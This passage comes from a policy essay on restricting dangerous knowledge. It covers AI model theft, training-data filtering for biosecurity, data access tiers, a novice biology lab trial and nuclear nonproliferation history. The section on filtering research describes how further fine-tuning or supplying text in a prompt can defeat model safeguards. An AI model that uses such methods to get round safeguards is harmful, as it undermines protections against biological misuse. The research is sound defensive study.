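The advantage fades like this only if the rival just runs the stolen model. If the rival can also build on that model, its next models start from the stolen model's level, and its whole research programme stays $L$ months ahead of where it would have been. Weights alone probably won't let the rival do this, because it also needs the methods for training the next model.

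Training methods are valuable even without the weights. At the historical rate, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, so methods that are $L$ months ahead reduce it by a factor of $2^{L/8}$. If a rival with 100,000 chips obtained the leader's methods, it could train as if it had about 141,000 chips if its models were four months behind, or 200,000 if they were eight months behind. This assumes that the rival's methods trail by as much as its models do.

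The gain can exceed $L$ if the stolen model speeds up the rival's research. If research goes $k$ times as fast during the $L$ months the rival would otherwise have needed to build an equal model, the total gain is

$$G = L + (k-1)L = kL$$

measured in months of progress at the rival's old pace.

| What the rival can do with the stolen model | Gain with a 4-month lag | Gain with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
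| Only run it | 4 months, falling to none | 8 months, falling to none |
| Build on it | 4 months | 8 months |
| Build on it and work 25% faster | 5 months | 10 months |
| Build on it and work twice as fast | 8 months | 16 months |

Anthropic also includes a doubling of the pace of progress in its definition of the point at which AI research would call for security close to SL4. In its example, computing power and efficiency together grow 9-fold in a year at the normal pace and 81-fold at double that pace. It notes that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. One likely reason is that researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, so a rival short of chips would gain less from a stolen model.

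When an AI model has already doubled the speed of a laboratory's work, the lag in months understates how far behind its rivals are. The laboratory makes eight months of ordinary progress in four months, and a rival without such a model would need eight months to repeat it.

### Does security matter when the lag is short?

For a model already on sale, these sums partly support the sceptics. If anyone will be able to download an equally good model in four months, a thief gains four months at most. Rivals can also copy some of the model's skill from its answers. The theft does more harm if the thief publishes the weights, because every attacker then gets them early, but that advantage is also temporary.

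The best reply is that a thief could take a laboratory's newest model before its release, when outsiders can't download it, use it or train on its answers. The thief would then gain the months before release as well. OpenAI finished GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. With a wait that long, stealing the model on completion would raise a four-month gain, counted from release, to eleven months, and an eight-month gain to fifteen. GPT-4's wait may have been unusually long, but even a two-month wait would raise a four-month gain to six.

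Anthropic has at least one such model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) reports that an unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. One internal test isn't enough to estimate how much faster a rival would work with Model 2, but this is the kind of skill that would raise $k$. Zvi suggests that Anthropic may be holding the model back because it is specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release. Lawfare warns that some of the most serious future risks might come from models that companies use internally.

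Protection against theft also suits a frontier target, because the same guarded servers protect each new model. This protection is useful even though last year's capability has already spread. Toner says her case against nonproliferation does not apply to frontier targets.

The reply holds only if the laboratory is well ahead of the thief. A rival with an equally good unreleased model would gain almost nothing from the weights, though it might still learn something from the methods.

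### The costs of secrecy

RAND's 2026 report also defines five security levels for training methods. The first two require little more than ordinary good practice. At the third, a company labels documents by sensitivity, bans personal devices from AI research and watches its staff for unusual behaviour. The fourth adds reviews of what employees publish and strict rules on foreign travel. At the fifth, researchers may have to live on site, and nobody may work in more than one of the most secret areas. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so these rules would slow their work.

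Suppose, to use an invented figure, that strict secrecy slows a laboratory's research by a tenth, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If rivals are four months behind and secrecy would prevent a theft of all the laboratory's recent methods, secrecy is worthwhile only if the chance of such a theft is above 30 per cent a year. If rivals are eight months behind, the threshold falls to 15 per cent. Both thresholds would be lower if stolen methods also helped someone to build weapons.

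The best-known analysis of secrecy's wider effects is *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He separately considers openness about several things, including source code, science, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. In the short term, he expects more openness to be mostly good, because more people can use what already exists. In the long term, he worries that sharing code and science would narrow the gap between the leader and its rivals, leaving the leader less time to make its system safe. A leader that is four months ahead can spend up to four months on safety without being overtaken.

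Bostrom's worry supports secrecy only if the leader would use its lead to proceed more cautiously. Secrecy also makes it more likely that a small group will control the technology. His overall judgement depends partly on whose interests count. People alive today might benefit from getting advanced AI sooner, even at some added risk, but if all future generations count equally, avoiding a catastrophe matters far more than speed.

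In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that open models are easier for outsiders to scrutinize, but conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, at least at first. For those models, they propose giving researchers and auditors controlled access, which can allow some of the same scrutiny without distributing the weights.

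Guarding a closed model's weights hardly affects outside researchers, because they couldn't download the weights anyway. Secrecy about training methods hinders them more, because they can test how a model behaves but can't see which training choices made it behave that way or check whether the developer's safety methods work as claimed.

Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures was probably good for both present and future people, which suggests publishing safety measures and guarding the rest. But the two are hard to separate in practice. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a way to train AI on goals that people find hard to specify. RLHF later helped turn language models into popular commercial products, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues now use it as an example of a method worth stealing.

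## Biological data: withholding it from models when much is public

Biologists had to decide whether to publish or withhold a method well before AI companies did. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin submitted papers on the bird flu virus H5N1. Each team had altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to judge how flu might spread among people. Until then, nobody was sure that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals.

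### The dispute over two bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, reviewed the papers for the US government. In late 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls this advice unprecedented. The board wanted health officials to know that H5N1 might cause a pandemic, without telling anyone how to start one. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the board was also worried about an accidental release of the virus.

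Such a redaction mostly hinders people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could follow the method but not work it out themselves. The board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques, so a few expert laboratories could perhaps have worked out the method from the conclusions alone.

The plan also depended on getting the missing details to people who track and prepare for flu. The government said it was setting up a secure way to do this, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012). Three months later the board was still asking for a secure channel, and said many of the obstacles were legal. Without such a channel, a redaction would have kept the details from health officials as well as attackers.

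The World Health Organization held a meeting on the papers in February 2012, where the authors presented unpublished data. The meeting favoured full publication, and both authors then revised their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that in March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

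The majority thought that the revised papers did not give enough information for misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also expected the findings to help countries watch for dangerous changes in the virus, and feared that other countries might be less willing to cooperate on flu if the United States held such findings back. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper made misuse easier and doubted that surveillance systems could make much use of the findings soon. The government accepted the majority's advice in April (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*), and both papers appeared in full.

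The board was judging different texts in March, so its reversal does not prove that the first recommendation was wrong. The split vote is more informative, because eighteen experts had read the same paper and questioned its author, yet still disagreed about how dangerous his virus was. They agreed that officials should deal with such risks early in a project, not when a paper is ready to print.

### What Evo 2 did not learn

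AI developers can also leave information out of a model's training data even when it is public. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. Its training data contained more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants), although many of those genomes are in public databases.

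As intended, Evo 2 performs poorly on the excluded viruses, and ScienceBlog reports that it does no better than chance on certain tasks. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for ESM3, a protein model that did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left out viral proteins. Later work found that further training on the excluded kind of data can restore some of the lost ability.

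The Arc Institute published Evo 2's weights, code and training data, so the omission mainly limits people who use the model unmodified. It also makes the model worse at human viruses, and so less useful for designing vaccines or predicting new variants. Developers have had to weigh this largely by themselves. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some developers make their best guess.

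### Filtering text out of a language model

Removing a subject from a language model's training data is harder, because the relevant text is scattered over hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered the text more strictly for some models than for others.

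The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist and passed those with fewer than two, about 92 per cent. A small AI classifier could then read the rest and let ordinary biology through. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had caught. A milder version used the classifier in the last phase of training, and so removed 5 per cent of that phase's documents instead of 9 per cent. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

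The team measured what the models had missed with a multiple-choice test about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest of the four answers would get 46 per cent right, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version, and did no worse than the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

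More importantly, the effect of filtering lasted. When a model's weights are open, a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo safeguards that the developer added at the end of training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, and the models resisted this far better than models with those other safeguards. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the best of the other safeguards but made no difference to the filtered models. The other safeguards seem to hide knowledge that the model still has, while a filtered model never learned it.

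The team concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone who can run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training text. The test they used and its 24,453 accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce. That obstacle exists only where nobody has already collected the data, so it is much weaker for Evo 2, whose missing genomes are already in public databases in a form that a model can learn from.

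Filtering failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the question. The filtered models used the passage to answer well, and a model with a search tool could do the same with any public page. The researchers argue that a person who can search could read the page without the model. This seems right for a simple fact, but less so for a technical paper that a novice cannot follow. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal handling of the subject, stopped the models from using supplied text this way. No combination of safeguards withstood both supplied text and further training.

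These models were small and performed well below the best open-weight models of their size, and the test measured knowledge of facts rather than the ability to give practical help. A larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from related material that the filter let through. Filtering also seems to do little to prevent harmful tendencies such as abusive language, which do not depend on a few precise facts.

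### Restricting only new data

Evo 2's developers and O'Brien's team left the public data publicly available. Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict some data before anyone publishes them. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model might learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
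| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave, including their ability to cross between species | Only for users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | How readily human viruses spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | How altered viruses with pandemic potential compare with natural ones | Screening in advance |

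Researchers would use the data in the top two levels inside a trusted research environment. They would send their program to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. The operator could also forbid removing the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY, although it does not train large AI models. A trusted research environment would provide roughly the kind of controlled access that the NSABB asked for in 2012.

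The rules would apply only to new data, because restricting old data would burden honest researchers without doing much to stop an attacker who already has a copy. Bloomfield and colleagues also value open science for its own sake and want the rules to be narrow. The proposal would restrict about 1 per cent of biological data, according to an estimate in *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Pannu.

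For this 1 per cent, it matters less that much other data is public. The restricted data would mostly link a virus's genes to its behaviour. Producing such data takes a laboratory, money and expertise, so a group that cannot download them would find them hard to replace. In the formula for the value of a delay, $d_i$ could be years for that group and close to zero for a state with its own virus laboratories. The delay may shrink with time because large-scale methods of collecting such data are improving quickly.

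All this assumes that models need the restricted data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, restricting laboratory measurements will protect little, and they say their proposed levels would need revision. The results from Evo 2 and ESM3 do not settle whether models need these measurements, because their developers withheld sequences and structures, much of which is already public. The proposal puts its tightest limits on measurements of how viruses behave, and there is less evidence about those. Training the same model with and without such measurements would test this directly, and Bloomfield and colleagues call for studies of this kind.

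Support for the proposal is also a little weaker than some reports suggest. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, researchers at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering endorsed data controls in general. Axios writes that these researchers, more than 100 of them, endorsed the framework itself.

The restrictions could do harm in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, when nobody knew that it would cause a pandemic. Vaccine developers were using such data well before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but only after a panel decided that the outbreak was serious enough. A rule that lifts them automatically for any newly discovered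 human virus would avoid this delay, but it would also open the data when experts know least about the virus.

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write clear rules that bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, get an answer by a fixed deadline and be able to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this works in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Researchers in a country without such rules can publish comparable data for everyone.

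NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes controlling the tools instead, with stricter checks on users of riskier tools. Developers could do this by offering the tools through online services, even if the training data were public. But many of these tools come from university laboratories, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) doubts that they will restrict access this way. Universities have only recently begun to reward academics for publishing code and weights, and a laboratory that runs a service has to pay for it every year.

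### Is information what limits misuse?

A person who wants to misuse biology needs more than information. They also need practical skill and the right materials, and failing at any of these is enough to stop them. If the chances of managing each are independent, the chance of success is

$$P = p_I \, p_S \, p_M$$

for information, skill and materials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 90 per cent chance of finding the information in public sources, a 10 per cent chance of acquiring the skill and a 50 per cent chance of getting the materials. The chance of success is 4.5 per cent. An AI model that supplied all the information would raise it only to 5 per cent. A model that taught the novice well enough to double $p_S$ would raise it to 9 per cent.

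Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how language models affect novices' performance in a real laboratory, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in summer 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks modelled on laboratory work that has both medical and harmful uses. Three tasks made up the core of the workflow.

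| | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core completion that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |

So few people finished the core tasks that the first row is weak evidence about the models' effect. Given the success rate in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models could therefore be a small hindrance or make success about two and a half times as likely, though the estimated probability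 of some gain is about 85 per cent.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the group with language models. That group completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. People who get further in eight weeks might finish if they had longer.

The trial made the work easier in some ways than it would be for an attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to join the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, since they worked four hours a day and could not study at home. The larger problem with applying the result now is that the models date from mid-2025 and are far behind those of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst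 that frontier models could do.

### Tacit knowledge in the laboratory

A common explanation for such low success rates is a lack of tacit knowledge. A written procedure can include instructions to keep a sample free of contamination and check that cells look healthy, but a beginner can't easily learn from it the habits that prevent contamination or how to recognize healthy cells. People usually learn these things at the bench from a colleague who watches them and corrects their mistakes. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, removing facts from a model's training data protects against very little, because the facts alone aren't enough to succeed.

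However, a language model might do part of the colleague's job. It can answer questions during an experiment and suggest from a photograph what went wrong. The leading models already do better than many experts on written tests of troubleshooting. Such help would raise $p_S$ as well as $p_I$.

In the trial it helped less than those tests would suggest. About 60 per cent of the group with models uploaded images for advice, but neither the number of images nor the amount of use predicted success at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video shows hand movements. The participants with models also found them less helpful at the end than near the beginning. Novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

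Two findings suggest that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than this. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard for people without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. And one of the hardest tasks was difficult partly because participants lacked correct information. The models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, so participants who used them asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Newer models can correct such errors without being better at teaching manual skills, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology models that already make fewer of them.

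This makes filtering more useful than the formula first implied. A novice can look up a missing fact, but a model that never learned the subject may also troubleshoot poorly, since the explanation for a failure is often not on any one page. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on questions whose answers were in the supplied text, which is much easier than troubleshooting. Repeating Hong's trial with a filtered and an unfiltered version of a newer model, on equally harmless tasks, would show how much help filtering removes.

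The trial is much weaker evidence about the people the data levels are meant to hold back. Pannu is mainly concerned about specialised biological models, not ordinary chatbots. A trained team already has much of the skill the novices lacked, but may lack the very measurements that BDL-3 and BDL-4 would restrict. It would still have to make and test whatever a model designed. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that building large DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is still slow and expensive. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which can screen the orders whether or not the customer's information was public.

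## Nuclear weapons: widely known principles, controlled materials

Governments also rely more on controlling nuclear materials than on keeping the science of nuclear weapons secret. A bomb needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The basic principles have been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons. If controls explain that, they are an encouraging precedent for restricting a technology whose principles are public. But the reason may also be that few countries have the necessary skills, or that few want a bomb.

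### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning any country that might follow. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designs nuclear weapons, decided to test how much secrecy helped to prevent more countries from building them. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know what a few capable physicists could achieve if they knew nothing about weapons and could use only unclassified technology.

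The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They could read anything unclassified and get help with computer calculations. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no expert could give them a hint by looking surprised.

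The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. It lasted until the spring of 1967 but required only about three person-years of effort. Dobson and Selden learned whether their design would have worked only after they had described it to the experts. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody built the bomb, so the result rests on the judgement of people who knew the classified designs.

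Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. These three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and they had noticed possible leaks of secret information at the laboratory and in print. The experiment is therefore good evidence about a small country with a few excellent physicists, but weak evidence about a group with none.

Designing the weapon cost far less than producing the plutonium would have. An estimate attached to the physicists' report put the cost of the plutonium plants at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. Even if each physicist had cost $50,000 a year, the design would have cost $150,000, or 1/400 of the price of the plants.

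### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine published in Wisconsin, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Such a bomb is much more powerful than an ordinary atomic bomb but needs one to set it off. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, wrote the article. The government argued that it would help foreign powers, according to a news report from the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*.

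On 9 March, Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred The Progressive from publishing Morland's article, and he later issued an injunction, according to his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). But the information kept coming out elsewhere, as Parker (2009) describes in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the idea in a letter to another senator, which a Madison newspaper published in full on 16 September, according to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The government gave up the next day. An appeals court lifted the injunction after the magazine had been barred from publishing the article for six months and nineteen days,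 according to *The H-Bomb Case*, and the article appeared in November.

The injunction against publishing Morland's article probably prevented very little harm, even while it lasted. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968, and China had done so only three years after its first atomic bomb. Only a country that already had an atomic bomb could have used the article, and these precedents gave any such country good reason to think it could build a hydrogen bomb without it.

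The lawsuit itself also did some damage. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that it "backfired" because it drew attention to Morland's guesses and led officials to confirm some of them. A foreign physicist who reads a magazine article can't easily tell which parts are right, and a government that goes to court over the article makes it easier to tell.

The case concerned a general idea, so it does not justify publishing detailed designs. The Department of Energy still blacks out most of the Livermore reports. The National Security Archive has appealed some of these redactions but agrees that design information deserves special protection.

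### Few countries, slow programmes

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are still only nine (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). MacKenzie's approximate dates show that most of the countries that built a bomb took a long time to do so.

| Country | Programme began | First test or weapon | Years |
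|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 (uncertain) | 11 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |

The countries that followed the United States knew that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known in 1942, and the later ones had far more published science to draw on, but they still took longer than the Americans had. A good part of the reason is that producing fissile material requires large plants, however much the designers know. Inspectors and intelligence agencies also look for those plants. Allison and Herzog point out that a weapon's final assembly can take place in a small laboratory and is hard to observe, so monitoring has concentrated on the material.

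### Skill that documents leave out

Material may not have been the only obstacle. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, argue that building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge. They suggest that the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb, because this knowledge would be lost when the last people who had it died.

The physicists who planned the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos expected the design work to be easy once they had the fissile material. Their first plan called for 43 people, including five secretaries. The technical staff grew to about 3,000, largely because of engineering problems they had underestimated.

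Copying the bomb was also hard. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, and Soviet scientists decided to copy it. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people for the design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and the copy took slightly longer to develop than the original. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and they wrote down what they remembered. British planners had hoped fewer than 400 people could handle all atomic research, but by 1952 more than 1,000 were working on the weapon alone.

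These cases do not show how much of the time was spent acquiring skills. Every country in the table had to produce its material and design its weapon in the same years, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody can separate the time spent on each. America's second weapons laboratory, Livermore, is the closest to a clean test, because it had both the material and the documents from Los Alamos. Its first two bombs failed in 1953, but Livermore had deliberately tried something new. Other countries' first tests were mostly more cautious, and all seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

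Tacit knowledge can also be built into equipment that anyone can buy. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Michael Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first only a few gifted technicians could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine for it. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but doesn't stop it. News reports claim that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis thinks that, if they are right, this hardly sped up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the bomb.

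Governments have sometimes tried to control the people who have the skill. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States funded civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their expertise. Carrigan (2007) reports in *Learning to build the bomb* that the scheme made slow progress, yet the feared exodus to hostile states never happened. She argues that this is because successful programmes almost never recruit foreigners for important work. They send their own scientists abroad to train, often in civilian nuclear research, and then bring them home. While Washington was paying Russian experts to stay, Russia trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. The scheme might look like a success if judged only by how few scientists left, because that measure leaves out the Iranians trained in Russia.

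Allison and Herzog think that AI may weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge, because a language model could guide less experienced staff through practical problems. They describe the contest between hiding a programme and finding it as

$$\text{RAI}(t) = P(t) - D(t)$$

where $P$ is the ability of a would-be nuclear state to avoid detection, $D$ is the ability of others to detect it, and RAI stands for "relative advantage index". They start with $P = 20$ and $D = 50$, which gives the detectors an advantage of 30 points, and then let AI raise $P$ faster or slower in different scenarios. They chose these numbers for illustration, and they say that the model is not a forecast.

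Allison and Herzog also cite a more optimistic scholar, Montgomery, who expects states to have trouble fitting new technology into their nuclear programmes, as they have before. They reply that AI is different because it is a general tool that skilled people everywhere already use. In 2025, models helped novices in biology laboratories only modestly, which gives some support to Montgomery's view, although a state would employ trained engineers. If the Livermore result is right, help with the design alone would change little for a country with good physicists. AI would matter more if it helped such a country to produce the fissile material or hide the plant that makes it.

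### Could most countries make the material themselves?

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that control of materials is also weaker than governments believe. He studied the gas centrifuge, which separates the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the rest. He thinks nearly every state could now build a basic version without foreign help or export-controlled parts. Centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect.

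His evidence comes from the histories of 21 centrifuge programmes, interviews with technical directors and formerly secret American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries succeeded with resources that many developing countries could match today. The technical requirements have stayed the same since the 1960s while ordinary industry has improved, so the barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

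Generalising from these countries to nearly all countries calls for caution, because the ones that started a centrifuge programme were probably more confident of their engineers than the ones that did not. Technical directors may also play down how much foreign help they had, and a country that has enriched uranium still has to build the weapon. But Kemp's main point, that far more countries could have built a bomb than did, holds even if only part of his claim is true.

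In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he attributes the difference mostly to politics. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never built weapons. Most states that are able to build a bomb face no threat that seems to require one, and building one would risk valuable economic and security ties. Nearly all have also signed the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

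If Kemp is right, controls on technology get credit for restraint that has other causes. In a hypothetical group of 50 countries that could afford a weapons programme, twelve want a bomb and five get one. Of the seven that fail, war or diplomatic pressure stops four, and a lack of equipment stops three. Crediting the controls for all 45 countries without a bomb would overstate their effect fifteenfold.

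The true figure in this example could be higher than three, because some of the other 38 countries may have lost interest in a bomb once they saw that a programme would be slow, expensive and hard to hide, which is partly due to the controls. Nobody can observe how many such countries there are, so the count of nuclear states is poor evidence for either side. The countries that tried to get a bomb and failed are more informative.

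### Iraq, Libya and the Khan network

Iraq's programme began in the mid-1970s and was still unfinished when the Gulf War ended it in 1991. The country had money, computers and a large trained workforce. Governments intercepted some of its orders, but it bought much of what it needed from companies in Germany, the United States, Britain and elsewhere. MacKenzie reports that its main weakness was a lack of people with the right skills. In 1981 an Israeli air raid also destroyed the reactor that may have been the programme's planned source of plutonium. Export controls therefore explain only part of the delay. The delay was still extremely valuable because Iraq did not yet have a bomb when it invaded Kuwait, though nobody could have planned for that benefit.

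Supporters of export controls also say that the controls expose buyers by forcing them to use middlemen and false paperwork. Iraq is a difficult case for this argument, because international inspectors largely missed its nuclear programme until 1991, after which they received broader powers.

A. Q. Khan's network is a better example. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned about centrifuges through work connected with the European enrichment company URENCO. He used this knowledge in Pakistan's programme and later sold centrifuge technology to other countries. Dennis reports that Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for making weapons. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. Libya gave up its programme two months later, though it had already been negotiating with Britain and the United States.

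The network can be used to argue for either side. One well-placed engineer supplied several countries for years despite the controls. But his customers had to pay a smuggler for machines they could not order openly, and each shipment was another chance to catch them. It is also doubtful that Libya could have used what it bought. Dennis wonders who there would have had the skill to run the equipment.

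Libya wanted to buy centrifuges, which seems odd if nearly every country can build them. Kemp treats Libya, and possibly Iraq, as exceptions because their governments ran research programmes badly, and he accepts that controls on technology make this weakness worse. He also thinks that controls still limit the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb, so he would keep them but put more effort into reducing the reasons for wanting a bomb. That seems the right conclusion from these cases, in which controls most hindered the governments least able to do without imports.

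### Uranium does not get cheaper like computing power

Much of what has kept the number of nuclear states low would not restrain the users of a dangerous AI model. A government considering a bomb risks losing economic and security ties that a criminal group breaking into computer networks doesn't have. Khan's suppliers also had to manufacture and ship every centrifuge, whereas a model's weights can be copied for almost nothing and sent abroad in minutes.

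Toner's imagined case, in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, points to another difference. A real bomb still needs about as much uranium or plutonium as it did decades ago, so inspectors can keep looking for the same thing.

Kemp's work complicates this comparison a little. Although the amount of material needed has not shrunk, producing it has become easier. A task that took the best engineers of the 1950s was within reach of many developing countries by the 1980s. But that change took about thirty years, and even now only a state is likely to build the plant required. In AI, if the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3,000 in ten years, even if chips got no cheaper.

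## Policy priorities: restricting access, controlling chips and preparing defences

Some advocates of restriction want governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, even though the computing power needed for a given capability falls every year. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes this as part of a plan to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. Others expect access to spread whatever governments do, and would rather prepare for that or drop the controls that don't work.

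### What each side wants

Hendrycks and colleagues would also rule out publishing the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills. They are pessimistic about relying on defenders, partly because operators of critical infrastructure can take a very long time to install patches.

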